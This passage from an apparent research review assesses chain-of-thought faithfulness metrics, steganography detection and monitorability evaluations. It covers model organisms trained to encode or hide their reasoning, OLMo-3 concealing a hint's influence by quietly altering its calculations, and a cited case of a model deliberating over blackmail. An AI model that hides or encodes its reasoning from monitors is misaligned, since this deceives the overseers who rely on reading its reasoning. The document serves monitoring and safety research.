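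The usual interpretation is that the model already had most of these results and did not use the written steps to get them. Kang and colleagues considered another possibility, that the model relies on the text until the text looks wrong. To test this, they recorded the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, during 20 other additions with unaltered text. They then imposed these weights on the model while it processed the altered text, so that it could not shift its attention away from the wrong number.

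| Attention weights | How often the model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Imposed from runs with altered text | 14.7% |
| Imposed from runs with unaltered text | 73.3% |

These figures are for the step where 511 becomes 611. The middle row is a control, showing that imposing weights from other problems doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered number. The most natural explanation is that the model normally reads the earlier sum from its text, but the alteration made it look elsewhere, which weakened the dependence the experiment was supposed to measure.

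But 73.3% may not be the natural rate, because imposing attention weights might make the model rely on a number it would otherwise have used only as a check. At one of the copying steps, imposing the weights from unaltered runs reduced how often the model followed the change, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the procedure damages some of the model's mechanisms. Three-digit addition is also easy enough for the model to have other ways of reaching the answer. It would have fewer alternatives on a puzzle it can't solve without writing, although each step might still be easy to check.

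The experiment also exposes a flaw in the mistakes test. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an error, two annotators agreed on how to classify 60 of the continuations. In 44, the model explicitly corrected the error, typically after writing "wait". In two, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the other 14, it reached the right answer without explicitly correcting the error, sometimes by inventing a step. In one continuation, the model dealt with a wrong number by rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.

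Lanham and colleagues' test counts only the two wrong answers as evidence that the model used its reasoning. A model that uses its written reasoning and corrects a mistake in it gets the same result as one that ignores the reasoning altogether. The corrections don't prove genuine reasoning either, since a model that had already computed the sum could also have detected the mismatch. Liu and colleagues' metrics avoid this problem because the model can't write anything between the altered text and the answer, although the model could still shift its attention, as GPT-OSS-20B did.

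### What defenders of interventions can say

One reply is that better edits would solve much of the problem. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of 511 to the same wrong number, the model followed the change in every case. Changing only the first copy had an effect 9.4% of the time, and changing only the second had an effect 21.1% of the time. The model's final answer never followed a change to the last statement of the sum alone, but it followed 99.2% of the time when the previous statement agreed with the change. A consistent edit is a better test of whether the model uses the text, because an edit that the rest of the text contradicts tests how the model handles contradictions.

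Another option is to have the model write the replacement. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning as it considered blackmailing someone. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had little effect on how often it chose blackmail. They then sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and kept those that expressed the intended thought. These had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. The sampled sentences left the surrounding plan unchanged 11.4% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other inserted sentences.

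This remedy doesn't transfer easily to Liu and colleagues' metrics. A healthy model won't produce irrelevant reasoning however often it is sampled. If the encoded organism paraphrases its own reasoning, the paraphrase will contain the same code that paraphrasing is meant to remove.

Liu and colleagues instead apply the same interventions to each organism and to a healthy reference model, so any effect of unfamiliar input that is the same in both should cancel out. This seems fair for necessity, since none of the organisms trained on examples with empty reasoning. It is much less convincing for substantivity. The internalised organism trained on the same kind of off-topic text that the metric inserts, under the same prompt, and the healthy model had seen neither. The healthy model's answers may suffer more because the input is new to it. The organism would then get the expected lower score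 even if it did no hidden computation. A better control would also have seen off-topic reasoning during training but would still work through its own puzzles in writing.

Defenders can also point out that models are bad at noticing edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open reasoning models, editing half of the chains of thought and warning the models that an edit was possible. Accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, it was no better than chance. When told that one step had changed and asked which one, the models could often find an irrelevant insertion, but they found a paraphrased step less than 10% of the time, which supports paraphrasability in particular.

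Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is an imperfect test, however. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models are biased toward answering yes to such questions. Napa and colleagues' design limits the effect of this bias, since a model that always said yes would be right only half the time. The more serious problem is that a model may react to an edit without reporting it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for this by writing part of a model's response for it. They asked models for simple preferences, such as between independent and blockbuster video games, and inserted text that argued against the model's usual choice. When they inserted reasoning into Claude Opus 4.5's response, it returned to its usual choice in 25% of cases while saying that the text was its own. Across the models they tested, how well a model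 identified inserted text was almost unrelated to how often it resisted that text. A model's failure to report an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit left its behaviour undisturbed. The model may simply have had a strong preference or, as in the addition experiment, access to the right answer from elsewhere.

### Comparing readers instead of texts

Researchers can also look for a code without altering the text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) compare how useful the same text is to a Receiver, which knows the code, and a Sentinel, which has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. If the text contains hidden information, it should help the Receiver more.

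They first define how much a text helps a reader. Let U(text) be the best expected performance the reader can achieve on some task with the text, and U(no text) the best it can achieve without. The usable information is the gain,

I = U(text) − U(no text),

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains,

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel).

Suppose both readers solve 20% of puzzles without the text, and with it the Receiver solves 90% and the Sentinel 30%. The Receiver gains 70 percentage points and the Sentinel 10, so the gap is 60 points. Dividing this gap by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 60/70, or about 0.86, so about 86% of the text's usefulness is available only to the reader who knows the code. If the reasoning were in plain English, both readers should gain about equally and the gap would be near zero.

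Anwar and colleagues' definition works with any measure of performance, such as accuracy. They avoid comparing log-probabilities between models because differences in style can distort the comparison. The definition needs no sample of normal reasoning for comparison, and it covers codes that survive a paraphrase, which a test of paraphrasability would miss. Since nobody edits the text, the objection about altered reasoning doesn't apply in the same form, although text written by one model may still be unfamiliar to another.

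The difficulty is now choosing the Sentinel. A Sentinel that is worse at the puzzle may fail to follow ordinary reasoning, which would produce a gap even without a code. One that is too good at breaking codes would make the gap small, even if the organism depended completely on the code and a paraphrase that removed it stopped the organism from answering correctly. Such a Sentinel could probably crack Liu and colleagues' simple codebook for the swapping puzzle, for example.

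Internalised reasoning could also produce a positive gap, even though the text contains no message. Pfau and colleagues' results with dots suggest that off-topic text may help a model that has learned to compute while reading it, but not a Sentinel that hasn't. Replacing the text with other irrelevant text of the same length would distinguish internalised from encoded reasoning, since the replacement should destroy a code but leave the extra computation intact.

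## How the metrics scored on the trained models

To calibrate their metrics, Liu and colleagues predicted how each organism's three scores should change, then tracked the scores as training introduced the flaw. They measured every model, including the healthy control, before fine-tuning (step 0) and after 14, 30, 46 and 62 training steps. Each time, they sampled reasoning and answers to a set of puzzles, scored every sample, and compared the distribution of scores with the one from step 0.

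### A predicted pattern for each flaw

The comparison uses Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average at step 0 − average at the checkpoint) / s.

Here s is the pooled standard deviation. For two samples of equal size, s² is the mean of their variances. Higher scores are healthier on all three metrics, so a positive d means the score has worsened since step 0.

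Suppose, with invented numbers, that mean necessity over 100 puzzles falls from 0.30 (standard deviation 0.22) at step 0 to 0.14 (standard deviation 0.18) after training. Then s = √((0.22² + 0.18²)/2) ≈ 0.20 and d = 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, which is large by the usual rule of thumb. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the same fall would give a d of 0.4.

Liu and colleagues predicted these values of d:

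| Organism | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Positive | No prediction | No prediction |
| Internalised | About zero | About zero | Positive |
| Encoded | About zero | Positive | About zero |

The three scores aren't combined into a single health score, because the pattern across them is supposed to identify the flaw. A fall in necessity points to post-hoc reasoning, whatever the other two scores do. If necessity holds steady, a fall in one of the other scores should indicate whether the reasoning is internalised or encoded.

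### The expected score fell in each organism

The main predictions held. Compared with the healthy control, the post-hoc organism scored lower on necessity, the encoded one on paraphrasability and the internalised one on substantivity. Liu and colleagues conclude that the metrics can be used to tell the three flaws apart.

The predictions of "about zero" were less accurate. At the last checkpoint, the encoded organism's d for substantivity was still positive on Calendar Arithmetic and negative on Largest Island. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer training might be needed for the metric to settle. A positive d for substantivity is also the sign of internalised reasoning, so on Calendar Arithmetic the encoded organism showed signs of both encoded and internalised reasoning. It was probably only encoding its reasoning, since its accuracy there was far above that of the organism that wrote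 about something else.

The signals also appeared at different speeds, and one of them faded. Paraphrasability separated the encoded organism most clearly at the early checkpoints and less clearly later, especially on Largest Island. This is unexpected if training was steadily strengthening the code. The organism's accuracy on Largest Island fell from 96% to 61% over the same period, and the formula may explain part of the fading. A paraphrase that cuts the answer's probability by a third scores −0.66 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but only −0.28 if it falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A model that becomes less sure of its answers will therefore seem to depend less on its wording, even if paraphrasing lowers the probability by the same proportion.

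Other explanations are less innocent. The model organism may have stopped using what it wrote, or it may have used more code words as it trained, and GPT-4o-mini may have copied words such as "plankton" and "minnow" unchanged. The underlying probabilities would help to distinguish these explanations. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested only the finished model would have seen the signal at its weakest, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend measuring throughout training.

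### Where the averages actually lay

Cohen's d shows how far a score moved but not where it started. Liu and colleagues also plot the average scores themselves and say that these behave as predicted. The scales of the plots suggest otherwise. They show roughly how far the averages ranged across all the plotted models and checkpoints:

| Metric | Predicted for a healthy model | Binary Alternation | Calendar Arithmetic | Largest Island |
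|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Positive | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.15 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| Paraphrasability | Zero | −0.45 to −0.05 | −0.25 to 0 | −0.50 to −0.15 |
| Substantivity | Positive | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.60 |

On Binary Alternation and Largest Island, no model's paraphrasability reached zero, and that includes the healthy control. There is a statistical reason to expect this. The model samples its answer after reading the original text, so on average that answer will be likelier after the original text than after any other. Averaged over sampled answers, L′ − L equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, which is never negative. Even a harmless rewording that nudges the distribution at random therefore tends to lower the score. (Dividing by L′ + L means that an average can still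 land on the other side of zero, as some of the necessity scores did.)

The necessity scores are more surprising because they were low even though Liu and colleagues chose puzzles that Qwen3-4B could rarely solve without reasoning. On Calendar Arithmetic, even the healthy control averaged close to zero, the score predicted for a post-hoc model. Necessity would be about 0.93 if removing the reasoning lowered the answer's probability from 0.93 to 0.15, in line with Qwen's accuracies on that task. On Binary Alternation, the highest averages were around 0.35, which is the score for a single answer whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

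An average over puzzles can hide a mixture of large and small effects, so these conversions are only a guide. They still suggest that OLMo-3-7B-Think depends on its written reasoning much less than the task selection implied, or that the scores partly reflect something other than the solution, such as how the model formats its answer. Either way, the sign of a score isn't enough to diagnose a model, because every model would look post-hoc on Calendar Arithmetic.

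Substantivity has a similar problem. The internalised organism should score zero, but on Binary Alternation and Largest Island every average stayed above zero. If its text was only filler, replacing it with other filler should have made little difference.

### Changing the paraphraser

Liu and colleagues checked whether the paraphrasability result depended on their choice of paraphraser. They give the encoded organism's scores for three configurations, two that vary the strength of the paraphrase and one that varies its length:

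| Paraphraser | What varies | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Strength | −0.048 | 0.058 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Strength | −0.037 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Length | −0.020 | 0.043 |

All three averages are negative, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the metric is robust, but they are very small. A score of −0.048 corresponds to a fall in the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.89. If the paraphrase had destroyed the code the model used for its reasoning, one would expect a much larger fall.

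In every row, the standard deviation is larger than the average's distance from zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, between a fifth and a third of them were above zero, on the healthy side. With enough samples, the averages could still be reliably negative, but a healthy model's averages would probably be negative too, for the reason given above. The check includes no healthy model for comparison.

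Liu and colleagues also don't say which puzzle or checkpoint these numbers come from. They can't come from the averages plotted for Largest Island, because those are all much lower. The check supports the claim that switching between two paraphrasers makes little difference to the score, but it doesn't show that either paraphraser reliably exposes a code.

### How much the set-up guarantees

Liu and colleagues designed each organism and the metric meant to detect it around the same idea. This is reasonable for a first test, but some of the results follow almost automatically from the set-up.

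The post-hoc organism is the clearest case because its prompt still contains the correct answer when Liu and colleagues delete the reasoning. Any model that can copy a number will therefore score low on necessity, regardless of how it uses its reasoning when the reasoning is present.

The design is defensible because the prompt can stand in for an answer the model settles on early. Such a model would hold the answer in its activations, and deleting the text wouldn't erase it from there either. The test confirms that necessity is low when a model has access to the answer without its text. This is a useful check against a known result, but it is also the easiest case for the metric.

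It is also unclear why necessity fell during training. Accuracy at step 0 differs between organisms, which suggests that Liu and colleagues ran the original OLMo under each organism's prompt. If so, OLMo already had the answer at step 0, and its necessity should have been low from the start. The later fall would have to come from something else that changed in training, such as OLMo's confidence in an answer it copies or its tendency to answer without thinking when told to. If step 0 was instead measured under an ordinary prompt, d combines the effect of training with that of being told the answer. Plotting the original model's scores under both prompts would separate the two effects.

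For the internalised organism, the substantivity test only swaps one off-topic text for another, which is a problem in practice. On Calendar Arithmetic, the organism's accuracy had collapsed to 11%, so it had little or no hidden reasoning to detect. Its substantivity still fell as predicted, which was a false positive for internalised reasoning.

Necessity couldn't catch this mistake because it was close to zero for every model on that task. In principle, it should distinguish a model that computes while it writes filler from one that is guessing, since only the first needs the filler.

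The encoded organism's test is the least circular, because its prompt doesn't contain the answer and its training didn't include paraphrases. Its weakness is that the codebook stays in the prompt, so the paraphrased reasoning no longer fully follows the instruction to reason in code. The answer may become less likely because of this mismatch or because the paraphrase removed information. One could test this by putting a correct solution in plain English under the codebook prompt. If the answer's probability fell just as far, lost information wouldn't be the reason.

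All these difficulties arise because Liu and colleagues measure each organism under the prompt that asks for its flaw. A developer checking a new model wouldn't know which prompt brings out a flaw, or whether the model has one. Measuring every organism under a single neutral prompt would be much closer to that situation, but the organisms might then reason normally.

### From a shift in the average to a detector

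Liu and colleagues propose using their metrics for periodic checks during training and for monitoring in production, where the metrics take little enough compute to run alongside the model. For either use, a detector needs a threshold score below which it raises an alarm, and an estimate of how often it would do so for healthy reasoning. Liu and colleagues report neither thresholds nor false-positive rates.

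Cohen's d allows a rough estimate for single responses. The table assumes that healthy and flawed scores both follow bell curves of equal width, and sets the threshold so that 5% of healthy responses trigger a false alarm:

| Cohen's d | AUROC | Flawed responses caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 44% |

Liu and colleagues' plots have scales that end at a d of 1.5, so the last row is close to the best result they observed. Even at that level, a monitor that judged one response at a time would miss more than half of the flawed responses.

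The metrics are much more promising for judging a whole model. In the invented example above, each average over 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall of 0.16 is very unlikely to be chance. But a score can also move for harmless reasons. A change in training data might make a model more confident or its answers shorter, and either could shift the metrics. To set a threshold, a developer would need to know how much the scores vary among many healthy training runs. Liu and colleagues have one healthy control for each puzzle, which gives one example of harmless drift but doesn't show how large such drift usually is.

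A model that shows none of the three flaws may still have an unfaithful chain of thought, so the metrics are meant to be used alongside other tests. They also require a model that reasons in text. They wouldn't apply to an architecture such as Meta's Coconut, in which the model reasons through its internal states, because there would be no text to delete or reword.

### Was OLMo-3 healthy to begin with?

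The raw scores don't have the predicted values even for the control, so the results depend on the comparison with step 0. That comparison assumes that OLMo-3-7B-Think's reasoning was healthy before fine-tuning, and hint experiments on the OLMo-3 family cast some doubt on this.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models, including OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with one of six kinds of hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed leak of the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one, which OLMo-3-7B-Think did about a quarter of the time. In those cases, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 56.9% of the time according to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Only two of the twelve models scored lower.

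A second method gave 80.2% for the same model. It first searched the reasoning for keywords, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Only the remaining texts went to a panel of three language models, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Sonnet applied that stricter test to every text. Much of the gap may therefore come from texts that mention the hint but don't present it as the reason for the answer. For a larger model in the family, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, Sonnet gave the higher figure, 81.0% compared with 71.9% from the other method. The two methods therefore disagree about which OLMo model acknowledges hints more often.

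A study by Arav Dhoot looks at where in training the omissions arise. AI2, the developer of OLMo-3, has released checkpoints from four stages:

1. Pretraining on a large body of text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

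Dhoot selected 100 questions that the pretrained model answered correctly at least twice in four attempts. He then planted a wrong answer in a block of metadata above each question and sampled 20 responses per question at every stage. A language model judged whether responses that followed the planted answer concealed its influence.

| Stage | How often the model followed the wrong hint | How often its reasoning concealed this |
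|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 1 in 10 | Highest of the four |
| SFT | Nearly twice as often, the highest rate | 43%, the lowest rate |
| DPO | Slightly less than after SFT | Above 50% |
| RLVR | Lowest of the four | Much the same as after DPO |

The pretrained model's figure means little. In 85% of its concealing responses, the text ran on at enormous length, often repeating the question, and in others it gave an answer before any reasoning or with none at all. The change between SFT and DPO is more interesting. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and gave in. After DPO, it more often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through, so that the hinted answer seemed to follow from its own calculation. Dhoot found this in 42% of the concealing responses at that stage. A related pattern, in which the model reinterpreted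 the question until the hinted answer fitted, appeared in 63%. (A response could show both.)

These percentages come from an automatic classification of the transcripts, which Dhoot compared with his own reading. They cover only the responses in which the model followed the hint, which after RLVR were fewer than 200 of the 2,000. Dhoot presents the study as a proof of concept on one model family with one type of hint. A smaller run on a second, harder set of questions gave results in the same direction, with wider error bars.

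*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which scores a model's explanations by how much they help to predict its behaviour, gives a more favourable view of the later stages. On OLMo-3 checkpoints of two sizes, this score rose through post-training, both for models with extended reasoning and for those without. The largest reasoning model scored highest after its final round of reinforcement learning. The two findings can both be true, because an explanation can help a reader predict what a model will do on similar questions and still leave out the hint that decided its answer to this one.

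This evidence doesn't show that OLMo reasoned unhealthily about Liu and colleagues' puzzles. Those puzzles contained no misleading hints, and a model that doesn't disclose its use of metadata on an exam question may still need its chain of thought to count the 1s in a string. The low necessity scores are more direct evidence against the assumption because they come from the same model and the same tasks.

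The stage study matters more for how developers could use these metrics, because it shows that a relative score depends on the checkpoint chosen as the reference. By Dhoot's measure, the RLVR model looks no worse than the DPO model but conceals more than the SFT model did. A developer who used the DPO checkpoint as the healthy baseline would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

### Counting what a monitor catches

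OpenAI avoids the need for a healthy baseline by measuring something else. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. Its suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, and they get their ground truth in three ways:

- In intervention evaluations, the researchers change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can find the cause of the changed behaviour in the reasoning.
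- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, for example a proof that needs a certain theorem. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that the researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

As Liu and colleagues explain in contrasting this approach with their own, OpenAI scores the monitor with

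g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate.

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything has rates of 1 and 0, and scores 0. One that flags a random half of cases scores 0.25. One that flags 80% of the real cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72. False alarms lower this score directly, whereas Cohen's d can be calculated without deciding what counts as an alarm.

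For comparison, if the threshold is midway between the averages of the healthy and flawed bell curves used above, a d of 0.8 corresponds to a g-mean² of about 0.43 for single responses, and a d of 1.5 to about 0.60.

OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Two of its large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can see reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI warns that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that the tests become less informative as models misbehave less often.

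The two approaches would fail on different models. A monitor could score perfectly on a post-hoc chain of thought that openly mentions the hint, even if the model never used the text. Only an intervention, such as deleting the text, would reveal this. Another model may depend completely on its plain-English reasoning but leave out the one fact a monitor needs. That model would still score as healthy on Liu and colleagues' metrics. A low g-mean² also doesn't identify the flaw, because encoded and internalised reasoning would both leave the monitor with nothing useful to read, and so might ordinary reasoning that is too hard for it to follow.

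## Checking metrics with edited models and revealing tasks

Liu and colleagues trained a whole way of reasoning into each model organism, and many of the doubts about their results come from how they did this. Researchers can also get ground truth about a model's reasoning with less training, by changing a single fact that its answer depends on, or with no training, by choosing tasks where the answer reveals how the model reached it.

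### The same answer for different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava take a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and make two copies of a model. They edit one copy to treat Berlin as the capital of France and the other to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no, but the first should explain that Berlin is the capital, and the second that London is.

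Each explanation is faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other. The researchers can give the Berlin copy both explanations, score each with a faithfulness metric, and know in advance which score should be higher. Both explanations support the answer "no", so a metric that only measures whether an explanation fits the answer would not pass.

Zaman and Srivastava call their measure causal diagnosticity. For a metric F and a set Z of such pairs, it is

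D(F) = (1/|Z|) × Σ d,

where d is 1 if F gives the faithful explanation the higher score, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 if the unfaithful explanation scores higher. A metric that ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 20 and gets 20 wrong has a diagnosticity of 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5.

Diagnosticity is close to AUROC, but it compares two explanations of the same answer by the same model, while AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one. With diagnosticity, it doesn't matter if some questions produce high scores whatever the explanation, which makes it an easier test than one on unrelated chains of thought.

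There are four tasks:

| Task | Example question | One copy's reason | The other copy's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is a city in France |
| Object Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple and grape are | Dog and grape are |
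| Multi-hop | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 4, Eastwood 7 | Baldwin has 3, Eastwood 7 |

For the main results, Zaman and Srivastava constructed the explanations to match the edits, because a model's own explanation doesn't always mention the edited fact.

### One metric above chance

They tested six metrics on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four are the interventions from Lanham and colleagues, scored by how far the answer's probability moves. Simulatability asks whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. It comes in two variants, one for explanations written after the answer and one for chains of thought, which makes seven rows of scores:

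| Metric (Qwen / Gemma) | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
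| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

In the published version, Filler Tokens, which replaces the explanation with dots, is the only metric that scores significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. In an earlier version, Zaman and Srivastava found that no metric did this and considered Paraphrasing the most reliable. Part of the change comes from how ties are scored. Simulatability originally scored 0.013 on FactCheck with Qwen, which makes sense only if ties counted as failures, and it now scores 0.501. Ties can't explain the whole change, though, because Filler Tokens rose from 0.280 to 0.893 on FactCheck with Gemma, and half credit for ties could have raised it to 0.64 at most.

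Some of the low scores do not reflect badly on the metrics. Both explanations in a pair give the smaller model the same answer, "no", so their simulatability scores nearly always tie. Paraphrasing tests for reasoning that depends on its exact wording, and neither explanation here is encoded, so its low scores are not evidence against using it to detect a model organism with encoded reasoning.

The Analogy column, which includes the table's highest score (0.94), deserves little weight. To check that the edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability, word by word, to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models did so almost always on FactCheck but less than half the time on Analogy, probably because they had learned the real capitals too well. Zaman and Srivastava call the Analogy results unreliable.

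### What Filler Tokens may be detecting

In the main experiments, "editing" a model meant putting the new fact in its prompt and asking the model to use it, without changing the weights. The Berlin copy is thus the same model with a prompt that includes the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, and the unfaithful explanation contradicts that claim.

That matters for the winning metric. Let p be the probability of the answer after an explanation, and p′ its probability after the dots. Filler Tokens scores each explanation as p − p′, so the comparison within a pair depends on

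(p₁ − p₁′) − (p₂ − p₂′).

Once the dots are in place, the two texts differ only in length. If p₁′ and p₂′ are about equal, they cancel, and the metric only compares p₁ with p₂. It then picks whichever explanation makes the model more confident, which will usually be the one that agrees with the prompt.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried a variant that replaces every explanation with the same three tokens, which makes the cancellation exact. Diagnosticity improved on three tasks and held steady on the fourth. However, a metric that removed nothing and used the model's confidence alone would rank the pairs the same way this variant does. The result is therefore weak support for substantivity's premise that replacing the text shows whether the model used it.

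Changing the weights would more closely match a model with its own hidden reasons. Zaman and Srivastava did this for Qwen with MEMIT, a method that locates and rewrites stored facts. Filler Tokens then scored 0.50 on FactCheck, down from 0.83 with prompted edits. The MEMIT edits were much less successful on that task, which may fully explain the drop. On Object Counting they were more successful than the prompted edits, yet the Filler Tokens score fell from 0.63 to 0.50. On Analogy the score rose from 0.56 to 0.77. Only the FactCheck differences between the two editing methods were statistically significant.

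Filler Tokens also dropped to between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks when Qwen wrote its own explanations. Paraphrasing did best, with 0.67 on Multi-hop. On Analogy and Object Counting, Qwen's explanations often didn't reflect the edit, so the labels may have been wrong. Wrong labels are less likely to explain the low scores on FactCheck, where the edits had worked best.

The advantage of using probabilities does carry over to Liu and colleagues' metrics. On FactCheck with Qwen, Filler Tokens scored 0.828 when it used the change in probability, but 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. In most pairs, both explanations had the same yes-or-no result, so the second version couldn't separate them.

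### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from the chain of thought doesn't delete what the model knows. If the sentence was "Refract means to bend light", the model can supply that fact from its weights and give the same answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the written text, from parametric faithfulness, whether the text matches what the model's weights contribute to the answer. To measure the second, they remove the step from the weights:

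1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. For one sentence, they fine-tune the model to make its content words less likely. The same training penalises changes to the model's predictions on four sentences from other questions, which limits the damage.
3. They ask the altered model for an answer with no chain of thought.
4. They return to the original model and repeat this for the next sentence.

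Their hard score is 1 if unlearning any sentence changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. Their soft score for a sentence is how much the original answer's probability falls after unlearning that sentence.

A changed answer counts as evidence that the step was faithful, provided the model otherwise works normally. An unchanged answer is ambiguous because the unlearning may have missed its target, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the written reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

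The lower bound fails if unlearning changes answers by accident. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the procedure but unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length in place of the real one. On Llama 3 8B, averaged over four sets of questions, they got:

| What the model unlearned | Chains counted as faithful |
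|---|---|
| The actual reasoning step | 36.3% |
| The same step with its words shuffled | 24.7% |
| An irrelevant step | 22.1% |

In one case, the model answered "eyeglasses" when asked which object refracts light. Unlearning the step about eyeglasses changed the answer, and so did unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

The hard score makes such accidents more likely because a chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. If unlearning a sentence had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-sentence chain would count as faithful 23% of the time. The scores did rise with the number of steps, and so did the scores for irrelevant steps. Subtracting the irrelevant-step score leaves 14.2 of the 36.3 points, though Mitsuhashi and colleagues consider it debatable whether subtraction alone isolates the effect. The remainder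 was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, and they suggest this is because larger models have more alternative routes to an answer.

Unlearning would be hard to apply to Liu and colleagues' puzzles, which they chose because a model needs written reasoning to solve them. The test uses answers given without written reasoning, and relies on the assumption that a model that gives the same answer with and without it reasons the same way in both cases. This limits the method even on ordinary questions. Zaman and Srivastava could use only some of their cases when they applied it in their work on hints. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each sentence requires its own round of fine-tuning.

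*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models to score better on one kind of faithfulness metric and checks whether their scores on the other kind also improve. It treats both kinds as proxies and doesn't claim to verify either, which is sensible because two metrics can agree and both be wrong.

### Answers that reveal how the model got them

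*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, a benchmark that gets its ground truth from unedited models. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, it uses tasks whose outputs can reveal which intermediate computations must have occurred.

A misleading hint is the simplest way to see how this works. Take an invented example, in which a model has to multiply 23 by 47 and the prompt mentions that a colleague got 1,147. The right answer is 1,081. A model that answers 1,147 almost certainly used the colleague's figure, because an honest slip would be very unlikely to land on that exact number. If its chain of thought works through a multiplication, arrives at 1,147 and never mentions the colleague, it has left out something that must have happened. (With four multiple-choice options the inference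 is weaker, since a model that simply got the question wrong would often pick the hinted option by chance.)

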